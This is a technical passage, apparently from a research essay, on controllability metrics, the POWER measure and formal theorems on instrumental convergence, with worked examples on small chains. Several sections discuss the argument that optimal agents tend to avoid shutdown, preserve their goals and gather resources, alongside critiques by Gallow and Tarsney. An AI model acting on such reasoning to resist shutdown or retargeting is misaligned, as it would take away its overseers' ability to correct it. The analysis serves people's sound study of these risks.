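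The square root of the smallest eigenvalue is the best reward an agent can get in the worst case, when its goal lies in the least favourable direction. *Submodularity of Energy Related Controllability Metrics* (2014) relates this eigenvalue to the energy needed to move in the hardest direction to control. The smallest eigenvalue suits a designer whose system has to cope with every goal, whereas in POWER good results on some goals can make up for bad results on others.

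The trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, is the best stand-in for average attainable value. The average of ℓᵀWℓ over all directions is exactly tr(W)/n, where tr(W) is the trace. This is the average of the squared best reward. Taking the square root before averaging gives a somewhat lower result, but it always lies within these bounds:

√(2/π) · √(tr(W)/n) < average attainable value ≤ √(tr(W)/n)

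The two bounds differ by a factor of 1.25, whatever the number of dimensions. If two systems have the same number of state variables, and one has at least 1.57 times the trace of the other, it has the higher average attainable value. When the traces are closer, the order can reverse. For example, diag(2.2, 0) has a slightly larger trace than diag(1, 1) but a lower average attainable value, 0.94.

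A large trace does not mean that targets are cheap to reach. *Submodularity of Energy Related Controllability Metrics* describes the trace as inversely related to average energy, which is misleading for a system like diag(9, 0.01). It has over four times the trace of diag(1, 1), yet reaching a random target takes 50 times as much energy on average. The relation that does hold is an inequality given in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*:

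tr(W⁻¹)/n ≥ n/tr(W)

The left side is the average energy needed to reach a target at distance 1. A large trace makes the lower bound on this energy small, but the energy itself may be much higher.

The choice of score matters in practice. Nozari and colleagues studied whether switching the input between nodes of a network from one step to the next helps. In a five-node network, the best switching schedule improved the trace by 35%. This was the smallest gain for any of their scores, and the gains differed by orders of magnitude. Even with the best schedule, the smallest eigenvalue was orders of magnitude below 1, so some directions remained very hard to reach. For networks of more than about 15 nodes, they used only the trace, because the other scores became numerically infeasible and too conservative. They note that the trace loses information about the hardest directions. This loss is acceptable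 when approximating average attainable value for linear goals, because these directions contribute little to the average.

The loss is serious if the goals are to reach particular points. Suppose each goal is a target at distance 1 in a random direction, and the agent succeeds if it can reach the target with energy at most 1. With diag(1, 1) it always succeeds. With diag(9, 0.01) it succeeds for 6% of the targets, and with diag(9, 0) for practically none. So diag(1, 1) does best for these goals, although it did worst for linear goals with the same systems and energy budget.

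Goals may also concern only some of the state variables. *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention* (2025) therefore uses a Gramian for the chosen outputs instead of the full state. Suppose all goals concern only the first variable, and "more" and "less" are equally likely. A system with Gramian diag(9, 0) then has an average attainable value of 3, and one with diag(1, 1) has 1. The first system's lack of control over the second variable doesn't affect its average.

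All these rankings except the one by determinant depend on units, as with the square and the thin rectangle. Measuring the second variable in units a tenth as long puts diag(1, 1) ahead of diag(9, 0.01), with average attainable values of 6.47 and 2.13.

### Why every state of a linear system scores the same

All the scores so far describe a whole system. POWER is useful mainly because it distinguishes states, so we also need to consider starting states other than the origin.

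From a starting state x₀, the final state is Aᴷx₀ + Cu. The first term doesn't depend on the inputs, so changing the start moves the ellipsoid without changing its size or shape. Haddad and Halder give the general rule that shifting a set by m adds y · m to its support function in the direction y. The best reward for goal ℓ is therefore

ℓ · Aᴷx₀ + √(ℓᵀWℓ)

If the goals are centred, meaning that ℓ and −ℓ are equally likely, the first term averages to zero and every starting state has the same average attainable value. For example, suppose the cart starts at rest with two steps, an energy budget of 1 and two equally likely goals, to be far to the right or far to the left. The best rewards are 101 and −99 from position 100, and 1 and 1 from position 0. The average is 1 in both cases.

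If the goals are not centred, the states do differ, but not because of their options. Suppose that three quarters of the goals favour the right. The cart at position 100 then scores 50 more than the cart at position 0, though both can make exactly the same changes to their position and velocity. (These scores are an analogue of POWER, not POWER itself, which Turner and colleagues define for finite environments and bounded rewards. A linear reward on an endless track has no bound.)

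Limits on the state change this result. Suppose that an agent on a track from 0 to 10 can move by up to one unit, and that its reward is equally likely to be its final position or the negative of that position. From position 5 it can reach anywhere from 4 to 6, so the best rewards are 6 and −4, which average 1. From position 0 the wall halves its range to between 0 and 1, and the average is 0.5. In *Computational Analysis of Control Systems Using Dynamic Optimization*, Kang and Xu (2009) propose measures of reachability that allow for such limits, for instance a requirement that the state stay in a safe region, and compute them by numerical optimization.

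A limited supply of fuel has a similar effect. If the energy budget is E instead of 1, the ellipsoid grows by a factor of √E, so an agent with four units of fuel left has twice the average attainable value of an agent with one. If the state includes the remaining fuel, then states have different scores. Using fuel is also irreversible unless the agent can refuel.

### Finite systems in which every state can reach every other

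The finite counterpart of a controllable system is one in which the agent can get from any state to any other with certainty. In the limit γ → 1, all states of such a system have equal POWER. This follows from Turner's result that, in this limit, a state has at least as much POWER as any state the agent can reach from it with probability 1. Since the agent can go both ways between any two states here, neither state can have more POWER than the other. The equality holds for every bounded reward distribution, so there is no need to count members of an orbit.

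A patient agent's reward depends only on the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. Turner and colleagues call a list of these shares a recurrent state distribution. If the agent can get from state s to state s′, then it can produce from s any distribution it can produce from s′, by going to s′ first.

Controllability does not determine how high this common value is. If the agent can move both ways on the five-state chain and stay in any state, then with independent uniform rewards every state has a POWER of 5/6 as γ approaches 1. If the five states instead form a ring and the only action is to move to the next state, the agent can still reach every state from every other, but every state has a POWER of 1/2, the same as a terminal state. The ring would fail the stricter definition of controllability that Nozari and colleagues use for linear systems, which requires the agent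 to be able to be in a chosen state at a chosen time.

An uncontrollable system can also have a state with more POWER than any state of a controllable one. The POWER of the first state in a one-way chain of ten states approaches 10/11, compared with 5/6 for every state in the two-way chain of five.

### Quick moves and reversible moves

Propositions 5.4 and 5.5 by Turner and colleagues describe the cases between these extremes. Both have short derivations from the definition of POWER, which are given here independently of the original proofs.

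Proposition 5.4 gives the upper limit used earlier for the chain, which is the expected value of the highest reward in the environment. For any policy, the agent's score is a weighted average of the rewards it collects after the start, with weights that add up to 1, so the score cannot exceed the highest reward. A state attains the limit if the agent can reach every state from it in one step and can stay in any state. The agent can then go straight to the state with the highest reward and collect that reward at every step.

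This condition is much stronger than controllability, which allows any number of steps and does not require the agent to be able to stay in the state it reaches. The earlier pair L and L′, treated as a complete environment, is controllable, and from L the agent can reach either state in one step. But the agent cannot stay in L′, so with uniform rewards the POWER of L approaches only 7/12 as γ approaches 1, below the upper bound of 2/3.

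Proposition 5.5 is the earlier bound of (c − b)(1 − γ) on how much POWER can differ between two states that are one reversible move apart, where b and c are the lowest and highest possible rewards. To derive it, suppose that an agent in state s first moves to s′ and then follows the best policy from there. This may not be the best policy from s, so

POWER(s) ≥ (1 − γ) · (mean reward of s′) + γ · POWER(s′)

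Rearranging gives

POWER(s′) − POWER(s) ≤ (1 − γ) · (POWER(s′) − mean reward of s′)

The last bracket is at most c − b. The agent can also move from s′ to s, so the same inequality holds with the two states exchanged, which proves the proposition.

On the two-way chain with γ = 0.9, one state, chosen uniformly at random, has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. The first three states then have average attainable values of 0.888, 0.942 and 0.960. The differences between neighbouring states, 0.054 and 0.018, are within the bound of 0.1.

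If a move is irreversible, only one of the two inequalities holds. On the one-way chain, the agent can move from state 4 to state 5 but not back. With uniform rewards, the POWER of these two states differs by 1/6 at every γ, whereas the bound for reversible moves would shrink to 0 as γ approaches 1.

Differences between neighbours can add up over long distances. If two states are d reversible moves apart, the bound becomes d(c − b)(1 − γ). For 50 moves, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, it equals 5, which excludes nothing because POWER itself lies between 0 and 1. The actual differences can indeed be large. On a two-way chain of 101 states with the same single-state goals, the scores are:

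| Discount rate | End of the chain | Middle of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.953 | 0.976 |

An impatient agent has almost twice as much POWER in the middle as at the end, although it can get from any state to any other. An analyst who treats POWER as equal everywhere in a controllable system assumes that trips between states are short compared with the agent's time horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps.

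### Settling without being able to steer

Controllability also differs from stabilizability, which means that some feedback rule makes the system settle at a chosen point. A feedback rule, like a policy, sets the input according to the current state.

A system can settle without any input. If x(t + 1) = 0.5x(t), the state approaches 0 from every starting point, so the basin of 0 is the whole line. But the input matrix B is zero, so the Gramian is also zero, and with centred linear goals the average attainable value is 0.

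A system can also need an input to settle and still not be controllable. Let the first of two variables double at every step unless the input corrects it, and let the second halve at every step whatever the agent does:

x₁(t + 1) = 2x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t + 1) = 0.5x₂(t)

The rule u = −2x₁ brings the first variable to 0 in one step, and the second approaches 0 by itself. The system is therefore stabilizable, although no input affects the second variable. A linear system is stabilizable if its inputs can control every part that would not approach 0 by itself. Every controllable linear system is therefore stabilizable, but the reverse is not true.

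A strong natural pull toward the resting point can reduce what an agent can do. Suppose x(t + 1) = ax(t) + u(t), with a between 0 and 1. The Gramian for unlimited time is 1 + a² + a⁴ + … = 1/(1 − a²), and in one dimension the average attainable value is its square root. This is 2.29 when a = 0.9 and 1.15 when a = 0.5. The second system recovers faster from a displacement, but the same energy moves it only about half as far because the effect of each push fades sooner.

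### A system that can be steered but not settled

In nonlinear systems, controllability doesn't imply stabilizability either, at least if the feedback rule has to be continuous. The standard example is the nonholonomic integrator, which the control theorist Roger Brockett used to illustrate his condition for stabilizability. Clark (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems view of Feedback Synthesis*, writes it as

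x′ = u, y′ = v, z′ = uy − vx

The inputs u and v set the velocity in the x and y directions. The height z changes only as a result of movement in the plane.

The agent can get from any state to any other by moving straight to the point x = y = 0, going around a square, and moving straight out to the target position. Moving straight toward or away from x = y = 0 leaves the height z unchanged, so the square has to produce the whole change in height. If the agent starts at the origin and goes right, up, left and down around a square with side 1, z stays the same on the first and last sides and falls by 1 on each of the other two. The agent therefore returns to x = y = 0 with z = −2. Going around in the opposite direction raises z by 2, and a square with side s changes z by 2s², so the agent can produce any change in height by choosing the side and direction.

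Yet no continuous feedback rule with unique trajectories makes the integrator's origin asymptotically stable, as *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021) notes. Asymptotic stability means that the system stays close to the origin when it starts close enough, and also approaches it. By Brockett's condition, such a rule can exist only if the inputs can produce every sufficiently small velocity, in all directions, at some state near the origin. The integrator fails this condition because the velocity (0, 0, ε) would need u = v = 0, which makes z′ zero as well. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does the same check with a version of the theorem that requires only that the resulting motion is continuous and has unique trajectories.

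The condition is necessary because a small constant drift can shift a stable resting point of a continuous system but cannot remove it. If a continuous rule stabilized the origin, the system would still have a resting point nearby after a slight upward drift was added. At that point, the rule's own velocity would have to be straight down to cancel the drift, but the integrator's velocity can never point straight down.

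Kalman's test would not show that this system is controllable. Near the origin, uy − vx consists of products of small quantities, so the linear approximation sets z′ to 0. That approximation is uncontrollable and its Gramian is singular. Driving around a square works in the actual system only because of the uy − vx term, which the approximation omits.

As shown earlier, in a finite deterministic system a single policy can give a target a basin containing every state from which the agent can reach it. For the integrator, the backward reachable set of the origin is the whole space, yet no continuous policy gives the origin a basin in which it is asymptotically stable. The earlier result therefore depends on allowing policies that choose very different actions in neighbouring states.

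*Relationships Between Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilizability* (2023) treats rules that change over time and rules that are discontinuous as separate problems, so Brockett's condition doesn't rule out settling under either kind of rule. Satisfying the condition also doesn't prove that a stabilizing rule exists. A related condition, due to Jean-Michel Coron, excludes more systems in Brockett's original setting but is often harder to check. In more general settings, neither condition implies the other. *On necessary conditions for feedback stabilizability* (2026) discusses systems that satisfy a generalised form of Coron's condition but fail a generalised form of Brockett's.

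Clark connects the failure to optimal control. The usual method finds the optimal path to the target from each starting state, then uses these paths to construct a feedback rule. When a system fails Brockett's condition, the surface that should define the rule folds over itself, so the rule cannot be continuous. For the integrator, the method produces infinitely many folds.

POWER takes the maximum over all policies, including discontinuous ones, because the theory of Turner and colleagues concerns finite sets of states. An analyst who divides the integrator's space into cells and calculates POWER will therefore count policies whose actions jump between neighbouring cells. A real controller limited to continuous rules based on the current state may be unable to carry out some of these policies, and POWER then overstates what it can do. In that case, the better choice is the version of POWER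 for limited agents, which averages over the policies that the agent would use.

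## Testing whether convergence on one target leads to states with more options

This section tests whether a system's POWER rises along the path to a target G if the system reaches G from a wide basin despite perturbations. One might expect this because such a system must cope with many obstacles and could gain options by doing so. The calculations on the chain apply the definitions and don't come from a source, except where the text names one.

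### A system that converges and loses options

The policy "always move right" fully meets the condition, because the agent ends up in state 5 from every start and after any displacement. But with independent uniform rewards, the agent's POWER falls at every step along the path. As γ → 1, the values are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and at γ = 0.9 they fall from 0.791 to 0.5. Robust convergence alone therefore does not necessarily lead to states with more options.

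Perturbations have the opposite effect. Moving the agent from state 5 back to state 1 raises its POWER from 1/2 to 5/6, and the agent loses that gain when it returns to state 5. The policy "always stay" fails Flint's definition of an optimizing system, but it preserves the agent's POWER in every state.

Convergence can lower POWER even without one-way moves. On the two-way chain with single-state goals and γ = 0.9, POWER was 0.888 at either end and 0.960 in the middle. The policy "go to state 3" raises POWER on the way to its target, while "go to state 1" lowers it for an agent that starts in the middle. Both policies have the whole chain as their basin and correct every displacement. Whether POWER rises depends on the target's location, which the definition of convergence does not specify.

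In the limit γ → 1, POWER cannot rise along any path in a deterministic environment, whatever the policy, target or reward distribution. This follows from Turner's result about reachable states, because the agent can reach each state on a path from the one before. In a stochastic environment, a chance transition can raise POWER, but the expected POWER of the next state never exceeds that of the current one.

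This result also makes the counterexample weaker evidence against the idea of expansion. In the limit, an agent's POWER already includes everything it can eventually obtain, so someone who is certain to be able to earn a fortune gains no POWER by earning it. With discounting, such gains can raise POWER, but only slightly. By the inequality derived earlier for quick moves, one certain step at γ = 0.9 with independent uniform rewards can raise POWER by less than 0.05.

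Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the expected POWER of the next state under each action. "Always move right" fails this test too, because in each of states 1 to 4 staying put would leave the agent with more POWER.

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* contains an example of convergence without an agent. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die at each step by a fixed rule. An "eater" is a pattern that absorbs gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. If the board contains only an eater and gliders heading towards it, eventually only the eater remains, whatever the number and timing of the gliders, and the board stops changing.

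### What the power-seeking theorems compare

Theorem 6.13 by Turner and colleagues concerns an agent that maximises its average reward per step, the case γ = 1. This average depends only on the agent's long-run behaviour, which the recurrent state distributions describe. From state 1 of the chain, there are five such distributions, one for each state in which the agent can settle.

The theorem takes two sets of long-run behaviours, D and D′, that are available from the same starting state. It has two conditions:

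- D contains a copy of D′, made by swapping some states in pairs.
- The behaviours in D and D′ share no states with the remaining behaviours that could be the single best for some reward function.

If both hold, the best long-run behaviour is at least as likely to lie in D as in D′ for most reward distributions. "Most" means the same as in the comparison of POWER over all permutations. If D also contains a behaviour outside the copy that is the single best for some reward function, the reverse statement is false.

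On the chain, let D′ be "settle in state 1" and let D be "settle in state 2, 3, 4 or 5". Swapping the labels 1 and 2 turns the only member of D′ into a member of D. The other condition, about shared states, holds because there are no behaviours outside D and D′. If a reward function makes state 1 the best place to settle, exchanging the rewards of states 1 and 2 makes state 2 the best place. Every reward function that favours D′ therefore has a partner that favours D. When there are other behaviours, the condition about shared states ensures that the exchange doesn't change their rewards and make one of them the best.

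Corollary 6.14 applies this argument to any single state in which the agent can stay forever. If there is at least one other such state, average-optimal policies tend to end up somewhere other than the chosen one. For state 5 with independent uniform rewards, the agent ends up elsewhere for 4/5 of reward functions, so "always move right" is optimal from state 1 for only 1/5 of them. This is consistent with the corollary, which describes what is typical across reward functions and allows any particular one to be an exception.

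Turner and colleagues use the corollary to argue that average-optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down. If shutdown is a terminal state, an agent that enters it can never leave, so an agent that prefers another end state has to avoid it. The argument does not extend to states the agent can leave. For example, a robot may pause in the centre of a room on its way elsewhere, and the corollary implies only that it tends not to stay there.

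These theorems differ from the claim about convergence in three ways. They cover many goals, whereas a converging system has one. They assume the best policy for each goal, but many converging systems, such as the ball in the valley, have no policy to choose. They also compare sets of end states and don't describe how POWER changes on the way there.

### Optimal for most goals but lower in POWER

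Even with optimal policies and many goals, "optimal for most goals" and "raises POWER" can separate. In state 1, an agent with independent uniform rewards and γ → 1 should move right unless state 1 itself has the highest reward. Moving right is therefore optimal for 4/5 of reward functions, although it lowers POWER from 5/6 to 4/5. The same conflict occurs further along:

| State | Share of reward functions for which moving right is optimal | POWER here | POWER one step to the right |
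|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The second and fourth columns match only because the rewards are uniform. A tendency to move right at each step doesn't imply a tendency to follow the whole path. In every state, moving right is optimal for at least half of the reward functions, but going all the way from state 1 to state 5 is optimal for only 1/5 of them, which is the product of the four shares.

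In Appendix B, Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action that seeks more POWER is less likely to be optimal. That action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3. The other action leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. They conclude that it is wrong to think optimal policies seek POWER by definition.

We get the same numbers on the chain if we add a starting state from which the agent can step to state 3 or state 4. From state 3 it can settle in 3, 4 or 5, and from state 4 only in 4 or 5. If state 3 has the highest reward of the three, the agent should go there. Otherwise it should go straight to state 4, because going through state 3 takes an extra step. Going to state 3 is therefore best for a third of reward functions.

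When state 3 is best, an agent that skipped it loses 1/4 per step on average. An agent that passes through state 3 when another state is best loses only one step, which barely affects a patient agent's average reward. The advantage of passing through state 3 therefore decides the average in POWER, which accounts for the sizes of these gains and losses, whereas the probability of being optimal depends only on which action is best.

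The two tendencies agree at what Turner and colleagues call a fork in the road. Suppose the agent must choose between a terminal state and state 2 of the chain. It can settle in one place after the first choice and in four others after the second. Moving to state 2 is optimal for 4/5 of reward functions and also gives more POWER (4/5 against 1/2). Turner and colleagues consider such forks reasonably common where actions are irreversible. The choice at state 1 isn't a fork, because an agent that waits there for one step could still go right later.

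### How strong the tendency is

"Most" in Theorem 6.13 may mean only a tie, as in the comparison of POWER. Turner and colleagues left open whether a million suitable permutations would guarantee a stronger tendency than one. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) answer that they would in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

They consider any decision procedure with an adjustable parameter, such as a reward function, and two sets of outcomes, A and B. Suppose that each parameter setting that favours A can be permuted in n ways to give settings that favour B, and that no two of the resulting settings coincide, even when they come from different starting settings. Then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. Ignoring ties, the share that favours B is at least

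n/(n + 1)

Their simplest example is a version of Pac-Man with three outcomes: being caught by a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Being caught has the highest utility in two of them, and eating a fruit has the highest utility in the other four, or 2/3, which matches the bound for n = 2. For the choice at state 1 of the chain, n = 4 gives the 4/5 found above, and the bound holds for the permutations of any reward function without ties.

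The conflict with POWER remains when n is larger. On a one-way chain of 1,001 states, moving right from state 1 is optimal for at least 1,000/1,001 of the permutations of any such reward function, yet this move lowers POWER under uniform rewards by about one millionth. A loss this small may not matter in practice, but it shows that an action being optimal for almost all permutations is not evidence that it increases POWER.

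The result doesn't require the agent to be optimal. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a simple learning algorithm that tries actions at random, estimates their rewards, then picks the one with the highest estimate. Another ignores its parameter and chooses an outcome at random. It picks a fruit with probability 2/3 under every setting, so every setting favours staying alive.

What the parameter controls matters as much as n. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has five possible first actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the agent dies unless it climbs down. If a procedure simply picks the action with the highest reward, and no two actions have the same reward, it will choose another action and die under at least 4/5 of the permutations of those rewards. If the rewards instead depend on what is on the screen much later, most reward functions favour survival,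 because the agent can produce many more screens if it lives. Having more options in the short run can therefore make a procedure less likely to choose survival.

### Retargetability as a counterpart of POWER

Flint uses "retargetable" for a different property than Turner and Tadepalli do. In Flint's sense, a system is retargetable if a microscopic change, such as one to a robot's memory, can give it a new target. No such change will make a ball roll to another part of a valley. A tree is in between, since giving it leaves of another shape would require changing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

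In Turner and Tadepalli's basic definition, a procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter setting that favours A into one that favours B. They don't require the change to be small or the system to converge. By contrast, a "stubborn" procedure, such as "always move right", chooses A under every setting. They list a lack of retargetability among the cases where their results don't apply.

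*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* makes Flint's version more precise. A pattern is robust for a property if the board eventually has that property from every initial context in a given set. It is retargetable for a set of properties if, for each property, a small change to the pattern makes it robust for that property in the same set of contexts. A glider gun, a pattern that keeps firing gliders, is retargetable because rotating it sends the gliders into a different quarter of the board. A pattern that works as a Turing machine is also retargetable, because changing its input makes it compute a different output. The definition doesn't specify how to measure the size of a change, which could be, for example, the number of cells changed or the complexity of describing the change.

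Retargetability is arguably the nearest counterpart of POWER for converging systems. Suppose the agent on the chain has a dial with five settings, where setting k makes it follow "stop at k". From state 1 all five settings bring it to their own target, from state 2 four of them do, and from state 5 only one does. The shares of settings that succeed from states 1 to 5 are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which are also the POWER values for equally likely single-state goals as γ approaches 1. The dial gives the agent a different policy for each goal. Without it, the score is 1/5 from every start, as for any fixed policy.

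The version of POWER for limited agents in Appendix C of Turner and colleagues has the same structure, with the function pol as the adjustable part.

The objection is that retargetability usually describes a whole system, while POWER describes a state. The Game of Life definition requires the same starting contexts for every target. If we require all five targets on the chain, only state 1 works as a start. If we require only targets 3, 4 and 5, states 1 to 3 work, and for target 5 alone every state works. Each extra target rules out one start, and the definition doesn't determine which combination of targets and starts to prefer. The shares above avoid this problem by fixing the start first, as POWER does.

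Retargetability also doesn't specify who can change the target. A factory robot that accepts any instruction gives its owner many options, but the robot still converges on the last target entered. If the target is set to state 5 and nobody changes it, the agent walks to state 5 and loses options as before. In Turner and Tadepalli's account of reinforcement learning, retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policies that training produces. Even if most settings of the training process would produce a policy that seeks power, inferring that a given policy does so requires knowing something about how its setting was chosen.

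*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* suggests that there may also be a trade-off between retargetability and robustness. If a Turing machine's surroundings change its input, it computes something else. On the chain, including the dial in the state gives 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of position and setting. If a perturbation is equally likely to produce any of them, the agent ends up in state 5 from only 9. These are the five combinations with the dial at 5 and the four others in which the agent is already in state 5. Basin stability therefore falls from 1 to 0.36. A designer could restore the robustness by protecting the dial, but this would make the system harder to retarget.

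Retargetability from a given start is a reasonable proxy for POWER when small changes are enough to produce a good policy for each goal, but it is a poor predictor of what a system with a known setting will do.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable. Their example is the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the learning algorithm DQN explores too little to leave the first room under any of the reward functions they consider, so it isn't retargetable in this respect. An algorithm that explores further may stay in the first room if the key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, and leave if the two rewards are swapped. This supports a link between skill and retargetability for outcomes that require skill, but it doesn't show that a skilled system must be easy to retarget after training.

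### Which kinds of power a random agent prefers

The theorems so far assume that rewards add up over time. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops this assumption and considers agents that care only about final outcomes. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events. Each strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. A position confers more power if it makes a larger set of lotteries available.

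Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a probability distribution. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike and leave a positive probability for every region of possible utility functions. It must also give zero probability to indifference between all outcomes. The agent picks at random when two options are equally good. Tarsney then compares four meanings of "larger":

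| The stronger position's set of lotteries… | Choice of a random agent between the two positions |
|---|---|
| contains all those of the weaker one, and more (inclusion) | more likely than not to take the stronger |
| contains all those of the weaker one in its interior (interiority) | takes the stronger with probability 1 |
| contains a relabelled copy of the weaker one's set, and more (permuted inclusion) | at least as likely to take the stronger |
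| contains such a copy in its interior (permuted interiority) | more likely than not to take the stronger |

On the chain, the outcome is the state in which the agent settles. Every lottery over the five outcomes is available from state 1, but only those that exclude outcome 1 are available from state 2, so state 1 has more power by inclusion. If utilities are independent and uniform, outcome 1 is the best with probability 1/5, and the agent then strictly prefers state 1. Otherwise it is indifferent and picks at random, so it takes state 1 with probability 1/5 + 2/5 = 3/5.

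This preference is fragile because it mostly depends on ties. If the agent is even slightly impatient, it no longer picks at random when its favourite outcome is 2, 3, 4 or 5. It chooses state 2 because the journey from there is shorter, so the probability of choosing state 1 falls from 3/5 to 1/5.

Interiority gives a stronger result because the extra power helps with every goal. Suppose an unreliable version of the agent ends up in a random state one time in ten, whatever it tries to do. Every lottery available to the unreliable version lies inside the set available to a reliable one. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would then prefer reliability, and would accept some small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing power may come close to this case. But he thinks real agents rarely if ever face options that can be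 ranked by inclusion or interiority, since most choices give up some possibilities.

Permuted inclusion is closest to the condition in Proposition 6.6. Tarsney shows its weakness with an example that has three outcomes. One position gives a fixed lottery with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the fixed lottery into one of the two lotteries in the choice, so the position with the choice has more power by this definition. Yet an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second takes the fixed lottery, and one with the opposite preference takes the choice, so a random agent is equally likely to do either. With independent uniform rewards, the choice still has higher POWER, at 0.528 against 0.5.

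POWER ranks every pair of states once the analyst has chosen a reward distribution. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can predict choices under all of his permitted distributions. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 expects 1 from the first position and 11/12 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 expects 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on whether such agents tend to value many outcomes or few.

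### The case for expansion and Gallow's reply

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argue that agents with very different goals will want many of the same things. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, summarises these as survival, the preservation of one's desires, self-improvement and resources. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence that only wants to calculate digits of π would still have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove potential threats. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to driving, where almost all drivers need to stop for fuel wherever they are going.

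For a converging system, this suggests that the path to a difficult target often leads through states with more resources. Suppose an agent must take one step to reach a fuel station, from which it can travel to any of five terminal states. With γ = 0.9 and independent uniform rewards, its POWER rises from 0.80 to 0.83 when it reaches the station, then falls to 0.5 when it arrives at its destination. The system expands on the way to its target but ends with fewer options than it started with. Some disturbances also require extra control, but that requirement comes from the disturbances rather than from convergence itself.

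The case is strongest if an agent can gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Tarsney argues that this would tempt nearly any agent that maximises expected utility, whatever it wants. Such an agent might decline if its prospects were already very good or if it had to give up a great deal to gain that power. If even the most powerful agents can't hope for such control, he thinks we may learn relatively little about their behaviour from instrumental convergence.

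Gallow objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be valuable to have to what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help someone achieve their goals, but the time it would take and the risk of failure keep most people from trying to become one. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible should not stop to gather resources, since that would delay delivery. We also can't assume that gathering resources has only small downsides for a superintelligence, because what counts as a downside depends on what the agent wants, and the argument is supposed to make no assumptions about that.

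Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random and asks which choices would be rational. He finds three biases:

- towards choices that leave less to chance
- towards preserving one's desires
- towards choices that allow more choices later

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. He does find a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later, which resembles the results of Turner and colleagues, but he denies that this amounts to seeking power in any intuitive sense. Even if power is defined as having more options, it isn't always valuable, because more options take longer to consider and may provoke resentment in others.

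Tarsney replies that inclusion and interiority cover several of the goals on Bostrom's list. If a dead agent has only one lottery left, which it could have produced while alive by doing nothing, then survival confers at least as much power as death. This supports a bias towards survival when survival requires no sacrifice. Gallow's objection about trade-offs still applies to agents that have to give something up to survive.

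The bias towards preserving desires would make a system harder to retarget from outside, since the system would have a reason to protect the mechanism that sets its target. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The other two biases can conflict. Gallow, discussing the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, explains that an action with more choices after it belongs to more contingency plans, but its results are often less predictable. He says he has no idea which bias will be stronger in a particular decision.

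A small example shows why. Suppose one action leads with equal probability to one of two states, and each state offers a choice between its own two terminal states. The agent has four contingency plans, one for each combination of choices. With independent uniform rewards, this action beats a single certain outcome for 2/3 of reward functions. Against an action that gives a free choice between two certain outcomes, it wins for only 47%, even though it has twice as many plans. Both of these actions have a POWER of 2/3.

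## When disturbances force a system to gain control or keep options

On the five-state chain, an agent that always moves right loses options but still recovers from every displacement, because the same move corrects all of them. An automatic pilot has to deal with gusts, passengers walking about and uneven engine thrust, and no single movement of the controls corrects for all of these. The best argument that robustness needs options starts from cases like this. A system that must reach its target whatever happens needs a suitable response to each possible disturbance, so the more it has to withstand, the more responses it must have available.

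Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* puts the conclusion in its most general form. Since a system could face an unlimited variety of perturbations, we should always try to maximise its internal variety. The argument rests on a law due to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. The law is a theorem, but it depends on an assumption that many robust systems don't meet. (Worked examples below without a named source follow from the definitions.)

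### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby describes a two-player game played on a table. The first player picks a disturbance, represented by a row. The second sees this choice and picks a response, represented by a column. The outcome is the entry where the row and column meet. Ashby assumes that no outcome occurs twice in the same column, so different disturbances met with the same response give different outcomes.

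Suppose there are 12 disturbances and 3 responses. By the assumption, each response can turn at most one disturbance into any particular outcome. At most three disturbances can therefore end in the same outcome, so the 12 disturbances must lead to at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes. A dial with 12 positions shows that this minimum can be reached. If each disturbance sets the dial to a different position from 0 to 11, and the responses turn it back by 0, 1 or 2 places, the right response always brings it to 0, 3, 6 or 9. The second player would need 12 responses to bring it to the same position every time.

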